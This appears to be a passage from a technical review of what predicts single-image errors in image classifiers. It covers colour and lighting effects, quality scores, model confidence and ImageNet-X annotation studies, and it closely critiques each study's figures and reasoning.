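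When Mertens and colleagues retrained networks with random hue and saturation changes added to the training images, stability under hue shifts improved by 19% for AlexNet, 13% for VGG16 and 12% for ResNet18, with no change in architecture and no loss of accuracy on the original photographs. This makes me doubt their conclusion that sensitivity to colour seems to come from a network's architecture. They based that conclusion on finding that sensitivity changed little between networks trained on different image collections, but this comparison suggests only that different ordinary image collections all leave these networks with similar weaknesses.

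### Coloured lamps and wrong camera settings

Coloured light and wrong camera settings are common in everyday photography, unlike 120° hue rotations. In *Convolutional Neural Networks, Illumination and Contextual Colors*, Doran (2022) used 11 scenes from an existing dataset, each photographed under the same 18 combinations of halogen lamps, a desk lamp and coloured LEDs. Five crops of each photograph gave 990 test images of objects such as a banana, a bell pepper and a bath towel.

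Both ResNets he tested did badly under mainly blue light. ResNet50 did worst with the blue LEDs at full power and best with red and green LEDs at 75%. Under the worst light, it mistook a Granny Smith apple and a bell pepper for jellyfish, a banana for an eel and the towel for a sea anemone. De and Pedersen found the same underwater classes with computed blue casts, so the pattern doesn't come only from deleting channels. However, he used only eleven scenes, and five overlapping crops of one scene are not independent tests.

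Doran then applied the grey-world correction, which rescales the colour channels on the assumption that the average colour of a scene is grey. Accuracy improved, most of all under the lights that had caused the most errors.

Afifi and Brown tested white-balance errors on a much larger scale. They recoloured each of 49,101 ImageNet photographs to mimic five camera colour temperatures in two finishing styles, which gave 491,010 images. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and four larger networks each lost between 10 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. One of the five temperatures usually looks close to correct, so the strongest colour casts must have reduced accuracy by more than this.

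Because these casts were simulated, they also ran 518 raw camera files through real photo software, using both correct and incorrect white balance settings. An AlexNet adapted to ten classes was 79.2% accurate with automatic white balance and 73.4% accurate with the varied settings. Correcting the casts before classification raised accuracy to 77.2%, and training on simulated casts raised it to 78.8% without correction. Most of the loss therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the colours, as it did with contrast at the 5% level.

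### Removing colour, texture and shape in turn

How much a network needs colour is easier to judge next to what else it needs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. They converted images to grey to remove colour, and smoothed away fine detail while preserving edges to remove texture. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid for smaller parts. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained:

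| | Colour removed | Texture removed | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96.9 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| CLIP | 98.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Removing colour reduced performance the least in every row of the table. The newer networks also relied less on colour than the basic ResNet50 did, and CLIP came close to the human results.

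The table probably understates how much colour matters for ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly images that a ResNet50 had classified very confidently, and the 16 categories are broad. Colour may matter more for identifying a dog's breed than for recognising it as a dog. On the full set of 1,000 classes, Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 lost about 16% of its accuracy on grey images, roughly twice the 7.6% that the basic ResNet50 lost in the table.

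The table may also overstate the importance of shape, because shuffling tiles adds artificial edges. To test this, Burgert and colleagues drew the tile edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle over the intact photograph. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet50 to 54% of its original accuracy, but shuffling reduced it to 7%, so disrupted shape still matters a great deal.

Colour mattered more in medical and aerial images than in everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on five medical datasets and five of aerial or satellite images. Converting the images to grey caused a substantial drop on most of the medical datasets and a notable drop on the aerial ones, where removing texture also did more harm than in the other domains. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. The loss for everyday photographs was minor, but those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while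 the medical and aerial networks were trained from scratch. Pretraining probably accounts for some of the gap, since networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were more sensitive to colour than the pretrained ones.

### A green apple and a coffeepot

Colour is evidence for a class if it changes the odds of that class once the shape is known. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{class}\mid\text{shape, colour})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{shape, colour})}=\frac{P(\text{class}\mid\text{shape})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{shape})}\times\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{class, shape})}{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{other, shape})}$$

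Granny Smith, a green variety of apple, is an ImageNet class. If 95% of Granny Smiths and 10% of other round fruit look green in photographs, seeing green multiplies the odds that a round fruit is a Granny Smith by 9.5. Coffeepots come in any colour. If 5% of coffeepots and 5% of the teapots they might be confused with are green, seeing green doesn't change the odds that the object is a coffeepot, so the colour is incidental.

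A network may use colour even where it is incidental. Burgert and colleagues found unusually strong reliance on colour in ImageNet classes such as coffeepots, ladles, sunglasses and chains, none of which has a defining colour. Perhaps the training photographs show these objects in a narrow range of colours, but the experiment doesn't test this. We can't tell from a drop in accuracy on grey images whether colour was good evidence or an accident of the training set.

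A colour histogram also can't be used to determine whether a hue shift should change an image's label. Suppose a photo of a Granny Smith on a white cloth has the same histogram as a photo of a coffeepot on that cloth, because the two objects are exactly the same green and cover the same number of pixels. If we rotate the hues until green becomes red, the apple should no longer be labelled "Granny Smith", but the coffeepot should still be labelled "coffeepot". Any calculation that uses only the histogram gives the same answer for both images.

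A histogram also cannot distinguish a coloured object from coloured light. If a green apple with channel means of 90, 160 and 60 fills the frame, the grey-world correction treats the green as a cast and turns the apple grey, with all three means at about 103. The same correction helped with some of Doran's images, but here it would remove the evidence for the class.

Adding the network's label helps somewhat. Given the results above, a strong blue cast together with the label "jellyfish" may indicate an error, but many photographs of jellyfish are also blue. One could correct the cast and see whether the label changes, but this again requires running the network a second time.

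A histogram reliably shows whether a photograph has any colour, but a lack of colour could explain very few errors in ImageNet's validation set. Only 899 of the 50,000 photographs are grey. If a network's accuracy were 11.5 points lower on these, as it was on Kihara and colleagues' converted images, they would add about 0.2 points to an error rate of 26%. Colour casts are probably rare in ImageNet too, since Afifi and Brown point out that people tend to discard badly balanced photographs before anyone collects them from the web. Images from a camera in use aren't filtered this way, so casts could cause a larger share of errors there than in ImageNet.

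## Predicting single errors from image quality scores

A no-reference quality score rates an image without a clean copy for comparison. Most such scores come from a formula or neural network fitted to human ratings of distorted photographs, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. They respond to blur, noise and compression as well as to bad exposure, so they might predict errors that brightness or contrast would not. Drenkow and Unberath tested this on single images.

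### Four scores on 3.75 million images

They chose four scores. BRISQUE measures how far an image's local pixel statistics depart from those of natural photographs. ARNIQA uses a network trained to tell distortions apart, and CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to measure whether an image is closer to a phrase like "good photo" or "bad photo". Total variation, the simplest of the four, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

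Drenkow and Unberath computed each score for all 75 corrupted versions of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They also recorded whether three networks labelled each version correctly. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a score $Q$ into a probability of success:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid Q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bQ)}}$$

They estimated $a$ and $b$ on 80% of the photographs and tested the result on the other 20%, keeping all versions of a photograph in the same set. The table gives the AUC for single images and the rank correlation between average score and average accuracy across the 75 groups.

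| Score | AUC, ResNet34 | AUC, ConvNeXt-B | AUC, Swin-B | Rank correlation across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARNIQA | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.510 | 0.01–0.13 |
| BRISQUE | 0.552 | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.25–0.43 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.599 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Total variation | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.485 | 0.05–0.15 |

Even the best score, with a result of 0.599, puts about two in five pairs of images in the wrong order. The scores also correlate poorly with average accuracy. The correlations have margins of error of about 0.2, so ARNIQA and total variation may be unrelated to average accuracy.

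Some ImageNet classes are harder than others, which could hide a relation between quality scores and errors within each class. Drenkow and Unberath therefore fitted a separate regression for each of the 1,000 classes. The mean AUC was 0.565, so differences between classes don't explain the poor results.

### Damage that moves a score in opposite directions

A single slope $b$ can only describe a relation that always rises or always falls, so it doesn't suit total variation. In one common form, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels. For the sixteen-pixel image with the bright square near the bottom, this sum is 820. Cutting the contrast to 5% reduces it to 41, while adding checkerboard noise, 20 grey levels up and 20 down, raises it to 1,500. Low contrast and noise both cause errors, so errors are concentrated at both low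 and high values of total variation.

The AUCs below 0.5 support the same conclusion. With only one score, logistic regression can rank images only by that score or in reverse order. An AUC of 0.477 on new images, with a margin of 0.001, means that the fitted model used the worse of the two orders. This can happen when a minority of extreme values pulls the slope one way while most images follow the opposite trend. A method that sorted images into bands could have made better use of total variation, but these figures don't show how much better.

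Pooling 15 types of corruption can also hide a strong relation within one of them. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an extreme example from Qwen2-VL, one of the models tested on multiple-choice questions about images. Its accuracy was 99% on clean images and at least 87% under five of six kinds of damage, including blur and compression. In severe low light, it fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. At those accuracies, brightness would predict errors with an AUC of 0.90 in a collection that is half clean and half severely dark. Among the blurred and compressed images, there would be few errors for brightness to predict.

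Drenkow and Unberath's results don't establish how well brightness or contrast would predict single errors. Neither was among the four scores, and ImageNet-C contains no darkened images, except any that its corruptions darken as a side effect.

### Measuring brightness and contrast directly

An older study from Madrid did measure brightness and contrast, and its results look more favourable at first. Sánchez, Moreno and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Influence of Contrast in Large-Scale Recognition of Natural Images*, used frontal photographs of ten people under 64 lighting conditions. They placed 20 small windows on facial features, such as the eyes and mouth, and graded each window from A to F by its brightness and contrast. Adding up the grades gave each photograph an illumination score. Across 260 test photographs, recognition $y$ rose with illumination quality $x$ along the line

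$$y = 0.764x + 0.272$$

and the researchers call this relation nearly linear.

This is good evidence that lighting affected the network, because the pose stayed the same while the light changed. It is weaker evidence that the illumination score can predict errors, because the slope doesn't show how closely individual photographs follow the line. Sánchez and colleagues' diagram of the system also labels the second quantity "recognition confidence", so the line may describe how strongly the network responded rather than whether it was right. The illumination score covers only the face, so computing it requires finding the face first, and a dark wall behind the person wouldn't change it.

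Their second experiment is closer to ordinary classification. They made eight altered versions of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by darkening, brightening or redistributing the grey values. They then sorted all 90,000 images into bands by contrast, using four measures, and calculated a small network's accuracy in each band. The table shows three of the measures. RAMM averages the contrast between neighbouring pixels at several scales. The researchers' own measure averages the contrast in tiny squares around the five sharpest corners in an image. These squares often fall on the object's outline.

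| Contrast band | Michelson: accuracy (%) | RAMM: accuracy (%) | Corner measure: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 31 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 40 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 45 | 44 |
| 1.0 | 43 | 51 | 41 |

Between bands 0.2 and 0.6, accuracy more than doubles with Michelson contrast and with the corner measure, but rises only from 31% to 40% with RAMM. Accuracy then declines in the higher bands of the corner measure, probably because strong darkening raises measured contrast while destroying detail. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that their measure could help decide whether an image is worth classifying.

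Their published counts for all eleven bands give an estimated AUC for predicting single errors of about 0.56 for Michelson contrast and about 0.55 for the corner measure. Ranking the corner measure's bands by the network's accuracy in each band, which allows for a relation of any shape, raises its AUC only to 0.58. Contrast had a better chance than usual of predicting errors in this collection, because only a ninth of the images are originals and the rest have deliberately altered grey values. However, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly, and many of its errors must have had other causes.

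In a more recent test on unaltered photographs, Singh, Verma and colleagues (*Fusion Under Component Failure*, 2026) compared faces that their system correctly classified as real or AI-generated with faces it misclassified. Contrast, saturation and sharpness did not differ detectably between the two groups. Mean brightness differed by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.048), which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58 if brightness is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A p-value so close to 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers test several properties.

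Compression was strongly related to errors, but the real and generated faces in this collection had such different compression histories that the file header alone was enough to tell them apart. Compression may therefore have predicted errors because it indicated whether a face was real or generated.

### What the causal argument can and cannot establish

Drenkow and Unberath also infer from a causal diagram that, without further assumptions, conventional quality scores should not predict performance. In the diagram, an image $X$ determines its quality score $Q$ and, separately, the network's output. The output and the true label determine $M$, which is 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under this structure, $Q$ and $M$ are independent given $X$, and changing $Q$ has no causal effect on $M$.

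Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For a particular image, the score is a fixed number and the network's answer is either right or wrong. Neither can vary, so they are trivially independent. What matters for prediction is whether they vary together from one image to another. The law of total covariance separates the two questions:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Q,M)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Q,M\mid X)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid X],\,\mathbb{E}[M\mid X]\big)$$

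In the diagram, the first term must be zero, but the second can take any value. If a network fails on every image with a brightness below 60 and succeeds on all others, brightness predicts every error, even though brightness and correctness are still independent given the image. A brightness score can also predict errors without causing them. Changing the score in a spreadsheet wouldn't change the network's answer, but the correct score would still help predict whether that answer is wrong.

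The argument would also rule out the network's own confidence, which is also a fixed function of the image but predicts errors well. Drenkow and Unberath acknowledge that their diagram doesn't exclude a relation and that they are looking for correlation, not causation, so the case against conventional quality scores depends on the measured AUCs.

Their more useful idea is that a score can predict errors if it depends on some of the same image features as the classifier. They describe this as making $Q$ and $M$ dependent even when the image is given, which can't happen if the image fixes both, as they assume. The idea does make sense as a claim about differences between images. People may judge a photograph by different features from a network, marking it down for a colour cast that hardly affects the network or overlooking fine noise that does affect it.

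### Adding the names of the classes

Drenkow and Unberath tried to bring the two sets of features closer together by telling the score which objects the classifier has to recognise. Their task-guided score, ZSCLIP-IQA, works as follows:

1. CLIP's text network turns each class name, possibly inside a phrase such as "A picture of a …", into a list of numbers, and the software scales that list to length 1.
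2. CLIP's image network does the same for the photograph.
3. The software multiplies the photograph's list by each class's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives 1,000 similarities, each between −1 and 1.
4. The largest similarity is the score. Two variants first convert the similarities into probabilities and then use either the highest probability or the entropy.

A clear photograph of a teapot should be very similar to the word "teapot", while a ruined one should not be very similar to any class name. The calculation doesn't use the photograph's correct label or the classifier under test.

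With the largest similarity, the AUC rose to 0.692 for ResNet34, 0.675 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.672 for Swin-B. Drenkow and Unberath also built more realistic collections in which only 1% to 20% of the photographs were corrupted, none above severity 3. On these collections the mean AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.57 for CLIP-IQA, the best conventional score.

The variant based on the highest probability predicted group averages well but errors on single images poorly. For ConvNeXt-B, its rank correlation with average accuracy across the 75 groups was 0.94, but its AUC for single images was only 0.60. For ResNet34, the correlation was 0.96 and the AUC 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Reversing that ranking would give 0.63, so the direction fitted by the regression must have been wrong. A likely reason is that the probabilities barely vary. If the software converts similarities between −1 and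 1 into probabilities without rescaling them first, no class out of 1,000 can have a probability above 0.8%.

When Drenkow and Unberath analysed each label separately, the task-guided score's AUC fell to barely above chance, like those of the other scores. They explain that fixing the label removes the association. But the task-guided score generally stayed ahead when they analysed the 76 versions of each photograph separately, which also fixes the label. Part of its advantage in the pooled data may come from separating easy classes from hard ones, which is useful for prediction but has little to do with image quality.

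### Scores trained on classifiers' behaviour

A more direct approach replaces human ratings with a record of classifier behaviour. In *AQuA*, Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021) first confirmed that scores based on human ratings predicted this behaviour poorly. For images with motion blur, BRISQUE correlated at only 0.1 with the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class.

They then defined a "classifier opinion score" for each distorted image. If a classifier gives the correct class probability $p$ and ranks it $r$th among $N$ classes, the score is

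$$\text{COS}=\left(p+\frac{N-r}{N}\right)_{\text{original}}-\left(p+\frac{N-r}{N}\right)_{\text{distorted}}$$

Suppose that, with 1,000 classes, the correct class has a probability of 0.90 and rank 1 before the distortion, and 0.20 and rank 3 afterwards. The score is 1.899 − 1.197 = 0.702. The drop in probability contributes 0.700 of this, and the change in rank contributes 0.002.

Paul and colleagues averaged this score over five classifiers and trained a small network to estimate it from the distorted image alone. The training images covered seven kinds of distortion, including increases and decreases in brightness and contrast. The network reuses the first layers of an existing classifier, which respond to edges and simple textures, and takes 14 milliseconds per frame. A second version worked about as well and needs no labels, because it measures how far the distortion changes all of a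 classifier's probabilities.

They tested the network as a filter in front of a face recognition system. It removed 17.6% of the false matches and about 0.6% of the correct ones, so most false matches still got through. BRISQUE removed 6.1% of the false matches and a similar share of the correct ones. The researchers had distorted the test faces in the same ways as the training images, so the network might work less well as a filter on unfamiliar kinds of damage.

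Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They made 250 degraded versions of each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ran 40 classifiers on them. Seven scores designed for human vision had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.39 with the classifiers' combined performance. A network trained to predict that performance reached 0.70. Predicting combined performance on an image is easier than predicting whether one particular classifier will fail.

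Wang and colleagues also distorted the object and the background by different amounts. Performance fell rapidly as the object became more distorted, but only gradually as the background did. A global statistic weights object and background pixels equally, so it may rate an image with a badly distorted background as worse than one with a badly distorted object.

### Learning to expect failure

The idea of training a separate failure predictor predates these scores. In 2014, Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced ALERT in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*. They trained it on 14 general descriptions of each image, including its colours, textures and edges, along with a record of how well a vision system had done on that image. ALERT could then estimate the system's accuracy on a new image without running the system.

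ALERT was tested mostly on systems that were not object classifiers, but instead divided images into labelled regions, located vanishing points or estimated how memorable a picture was. It predicted failures better than chance in all of these tasks. For a ground robot, it flagged images with strong shadows or bad exposure. A system's own confidence often predicted failures better than ALERT did, but adding the two scores together worked better than either alone.

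ALERT did best at predicting the errors of classifiers for attributes such as "wearing sunglasses" on categories absent from their training, where it usually beat the classifiers' own confidence. This makes sense because ALERT, unlike the confidence scores, had learned from examples of such failures. Sometimes a simple colour statistic is enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a detector for the attribute "red", which should not be trusted on a greyscale image.

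They judged the benefit by giving a system 1 point for a correct answer, taking away 0.5 for a wrong one and awarding nothing for declining to answer. In general, if a wrong answer costs $C$ points, declining is better only when

$$P(\text{correct})<\frac{C}{1+C}$$

With $C=0.5$, a system should decline only if its chance of being right is below one third. In the invented example of 1,000 photographs, the classifier gets 78% of the dark ones right, so a brightness warning would be useless. If $C$ is 5, answering everything earns 900 − 500 = 400 points, while skipping the dark photographs earns 810 − 375 = 435. In this example, the warning helps when the penalty for a wrong answer is between 3.6 and 10.8 times the reward for a right one. Even a weak predictor can therefore be useful when the penalty for errors is fairly high, but not so high that the system should never answer.

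### Comparison with the model's own confidence

On the same images, Drenkow and Unberath also tested the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability) and that of a different network:

| Predictor | AUC, ResNet34 | AUC, ConvNeXt-B | AUC, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four quality scores | 0.599 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| Largest similarity to a class name | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.672 |
| Highest probability from another network | 0.774–0.801 | 0.719–0.791 | 0.716–0.791 |
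| Highest probability from the same network | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.807 |

Another network's confidence predicts errors much better than any of the quality scores, so much of what makes an image difficult must be common to different networks. Part of that difficulty comes from what the picture shows. In a test on ten classes, *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that the most common errors were mistaking dogs for cats and cats for dogs. A photograph of a dog that looks like a cat can be well exposed, so a quality score would not identify it as difficult.

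Confidence also misses some errors, because a network can be confident and wrong. Paul and colleagues show a photograph with very slight motion blur that a classifier mislabelled with 41.6% confidence, which is high for 1,000 classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why such errors are possible. One of their networks describes each image with 768 numbers before choosing a label. Confidence reduces these to a single number, so they can change slightly in 767 independent directions without changing the confidence. Shin and Kim report AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 for confidence on groups of ImageNet-C corruptions, but only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are especially hard for classifiers.

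An image statistic might help with these confident errors, but adding a second predictor to confidence does not always improve predictions. *ShiftGuard* combined confidence, which had an AUC of 0.923, with a measure of how far an image's internal description lies from those of the training images. That measure had an AUC of 0.822, but the combination predicted errors less well than confidence alone. Shin and Kim found that most such measures repeat information already contained in the confidence. They designed theirs to leave that information out, and it matched or improved on confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons by AUC. Some gains were small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network.

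Changing an image slightly and checking whether the label changes, as one could do with hue, has similar limits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this with six mild changes, including brightness and contrast. Among images that a model had classified confidently, label stability predicted errors hardly better than chance. Consistency measures did add information on noisy images, and they helped more when the model was more overconfident.

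Testing whether brightness adds anything to confidence as a predictor of errors requires comparing dark and light images that received the same confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) used this design for a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from pairs of photographs. Over all pairs, the model's confidence predicted failures with an AUC of 0.797. When the pairs were sorted by confidence and split into quarters, confidence was close to chance within each quarter, while a small predictor trained on the model's internal features still predicted failures. The size and proportions of the images, the simplest properties in the comparison, had an AUC of 0.498.

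## What annotators found in misclassified ImageNet photographs

Neither a quality score nor a classifier's confidence explains why it failed on a photograph. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues at Meta (2023) had people describe what was unusual about each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 12,000 from the training set. They then compared the descriptions with the errors of many networks.

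### How the annotators described a photograph

Each annotator saw a photograph next to three prototypes of its class and ticked every way in which it differed from them. The prototypes were the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability. The form listed 16 factors. Two were about lighting (brighter and darker), and the others were:

- the object's colour, texture, pattern, shape or pose
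- its subcategory, such as a different breed of dog
- its size in the frame (larger or smaller)
- whether the frame cut it off, or another object or a person blocked it
- the background, other prominent objects, and the style of the image, such as a sketch

Contrast was not on the list, so ImageNet-X has no direct evidence about it.

Annotators ticked about 2.4 factors per photograph. They ticked pose for 80% of the photographs and background for 71%, which is unsurprising because two photographs rarely have the same pose or background. To find the main difference, the researchers also asked annotators for a short written description. Software then selected the ticked factor whose name most closely matched the description's wording.

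Annotators rarely ticked the lighting factors. They marked 515 of the 50,000 validation photographs as darker and 95 as brighter. Lighting was the main difference in only 123 of the darker photographs and 45 of the brighter ones. They ticked colour far more often, 12,995 times, and it was the main difference in 6,138 photographs.

### The error ratio

For each factor, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculated

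$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on photographs with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the network fails twice as often on these photographs as it does overall. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the factor's share of all errors divided by its share of all photographs. A rare factor can therefore have a high ratio and still account for very few errors, as these invented counts for a network with an overall error rate of 20% show:

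| Main difference | Photographs | Errors | Error rate (%) | Error ratio | Share of all errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 50 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Colour | 3,000 | 660 | 22 | 1.1 | 33 |
| Anything else | 6,950 | 1,320 | 19 | 0.95 | 66 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 100 |

The ratio for darker photographs is 2 (40% divided by 20%). If the network did as well on them as it does on average, it would make 10 fewer errors. Matching the average on photographs with an unusual colour would prevent 60 errors, even though their ratio is barely above 1.

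### Lighting and colour beside texture, subcategory and occlusion

The PyPI download page for the researchers' software, *ImagenetX*, lists exact ratios for four networks. ResNet50 and SimCLR share one architecture, and ViT and DINO share another, the transformer. ResNet50 and ViT were trained on labelled photographs, and SimCLR and DINO on unlabelled ones.

| Main difference | Photographs | ResNet50 | SimCLR | ViT | DINO |
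|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter | 45 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Colour | 6,138 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Darker | 123 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Blocked by an object | 80 | 1.92 | 1.76 | 1.99 | 1.93 |
| Blocked by a person | 60 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Subcategory | 586 | 2.11 | 1.62 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Texture | 283 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.15 |

Texture, subcategory and occlusion (an object or person blocking the view) have the highest ratios, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues name them as the factors most associated with mistakes. An unusual colour raises the error rate by a relative 12% to 19%. Darker photographs are harder than average for all four networks, but how much harder varies a lot.

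The researchers examined more than 2,200 models and found that the ranking of factors changed little with architecture, training method or amount of training data. A model's overall accuracy was a good predictor of its accuracy on each factor.

Training did affect how well networks classified photographs with unusual lighting. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that SimCLR differs from ResNet50 because its training included random colour changes. When they trained new ResNet50s with increasingly strong random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, the ratios for darker and for colour fell, but the ratio for pose rose, which they call a surprising side effect. Part of that rise may be arithmetic. If each photograph counts under one factor, the ratios average 1 when weighted by the number of photographs, so when some fall, others must rise.

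The lighting ratios are also imprecise. ViT is about 84% accurate, so a ratio of 0.78 for brighter photographs means roughly six errors among 45 photographs. The 95% margin of error runs from a ratio of about 0.4 to about 1.6, so brighter photographs could be much easier than average for ViT or much harder. For darker photographs, it runs from about 1.4 to 2.4, which supports a real association. The ratios become almost meaningless within smaller groups of classes. For photographs of birds, DINO has a ratio of 12.9 both for blocking by an object and for unusual shape. A ratio reaches its maximum, 1 divided by the overall error rate, when a model misclassifies every photograph with a given feature. Two identical values this high suggest that DINO did so for both features, each of which may have appeared in only one or two photographs.

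Combining the ratios with the counts gives an estimate of how many of ViT's roughly 8,000 errors on the validation set each factor accounts for. About 36 are on photographs whose main difference is that they are darker, and about 6 are on brighter ones. Texture, subcategory and both kinds of blocking together account for about 330, or 4%. Colour accounts for about 1,130, mostly because it is so common. Those photographs would have produced about 980 errors even at ViT's average error rate.

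The "darker" annotation is almost useless here for predicting whether ViT will misclassify a single image. It would flag 0.45% of the photographs that ViT gets wrong and 0.21% of those it gets right, which gives an AUC of 0.501. The AUC for colour is 0.511.

### What a tick for "darker" means

The annotators judged whether a photograph looked darker than the prototypes of its class, not whether its mean grey value was low. If the prototypes are night scenes, another night scene does not get a "darker" tick, however dark it is. If a photograph has a low mean grey value only because the car in it is black, the annotator should tick "colour" instead. The annotators' most common one-word summaries include "black" and "white" but no word for light or shade.

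Sorting photographs by their main difference adds more noise. One example on PyPI is a bridge that the annotator described as brown but the software filed under pose. Another is a tiger in a sepia photograph, which is filed under colour even though the form defines colour as a property of the object and sepia changes the whole image.

Factors also occur together. Colour and pattern have a correlation of 0.21, and about three quarters of the photographs ticked as darker have something else as their main difference. If dark photographs also tend to have unusual backgrounds, the background may cause some of the errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated their analysis with every ticked factor and describe the main conclusions as unchanged, but the results for lighting changed a lot. Brighter had the third-lowest ratio of the 16 factors when they counted only the main difference, but rose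 to tenth place, above darker, when they counted all ticks. Its position depends on a few dozen photographs.

Some of the high ratios may reflect wrong labels. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled as a husky, an annotator comparing it with three huskies might well tick subcategory, texture or shape, and a network that answers "wolf" counts as wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against a later relabelling and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the networks were least accurate. They suggest that this may explain the networks' apparent weaknesses.

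Choosing prototypes by a network's confidence has a similar effect. The prototypes are by definition easy for ResNet-50, so photographs that differ from them in any way are likely to be harder. Annotators can also only choose from the options on the form, while automatic searches for error patterns don't have this limit.

Newer evaluations have not filled the gap on lighting. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) tested versions of CLIP on ImageNet-X, but only on the ten factors with enough photographs, which excluded brighter, darker and both kinds of blocking. Computing brightness for all 50,000 photographs would be a better test of whether it predicts errors on them than relying on 168 photographs sorted by main difference.

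### Photographs that almost every network gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, started from the networks' errors instead of a list of factors. They trained 13 versions of a small ResNet, varying, for example, the architecture, the order of the training data and the optimiser. The networks were 69% accurate on average. If their errors had been independent and all photographs equally difficult, all 13 would have been right on only 0.8% of the validation photographs. In fact, all 13 were right on 48.2% and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%.

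The pattern was similar for 11 very different networks, including a transformer, a highly compressed network and CLIP. Meding and colleagues call a photograph "trivial" if at least 10 of the networks classified it correctly, and "impossible" if at least 10 got it wrong. They found that 46.0% of the photographs were trivial and 11.5% were impossible, so only the remaining 42.5% could be used to tell the networks apart. Mislabelling explained only a small part of the impossible group.

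Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the photograph and its label, whichever network is used. A network might be 70% accurate, getting every trivial photograph right and every impossible one wrong. Knowing only whether a photograph was trivial, impossible or neither would then predict the network's errors with an AUC of about 0.89. An image statistic could also predict errors well if it tracked whatever separates these groups.

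People can tell, to some extent, which photographs networks will misclassify. Meding and colleagues showed nine observers 149 pairs of photographs and asked which one in each pair was easier for a network. All the networks had classified one photograph in the pair correctly and the other incorrectly. The observers chose correctly 81.4% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81, far above those of the conventional quality scores. The comparison favours the observers, because the pairs left out all the photographs of intermediate difficulty.

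In a second experiment, eight observers answered three questions about 300 photographs. Average network accuracy was 64% when the photograph had a clear main category and 37% when it had none. It was 61% when the presentation was normal and 34% when it was very odd. Accuracy tended to be lower for photographs with more object categories (a correlation of −0.37). None of the questions was about brightness, contrast or colour, and the researchers did not measure these properties. Their results therefore don't rule out low-level statistics as part of the explanation. They conclude that no single factor they studied fully explains the split.

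The closest thing to a test of contrast was an experiment on an artificial dataset of random noise. All 100 classes had a mean pixel value of 128, and the standard deviation of the pixel values in each class was equal to the class number, so a network could tell the classes apart only by their contrast. Accuracy was close to 100% for the first 20 classes and declined for later ones, so higher contrast went with more errors. This happened because neighbouring classes were more similar at higher contrast. Class 11 has 10% more spread than class 10, while class 91 has only about 1% more than class 90. The result says little about whether contrast makes an object in a photograph easier to recognise.

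Some object classes were also much harder to classify than others. Sunglasses and ladles were among the ten with the lowest accuracy, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied unusually strongly on colour for both. Perhaps networks rely more on colour when an object's shape is hard to make out, but neither study tested this.

### Generated images graded by difficulty

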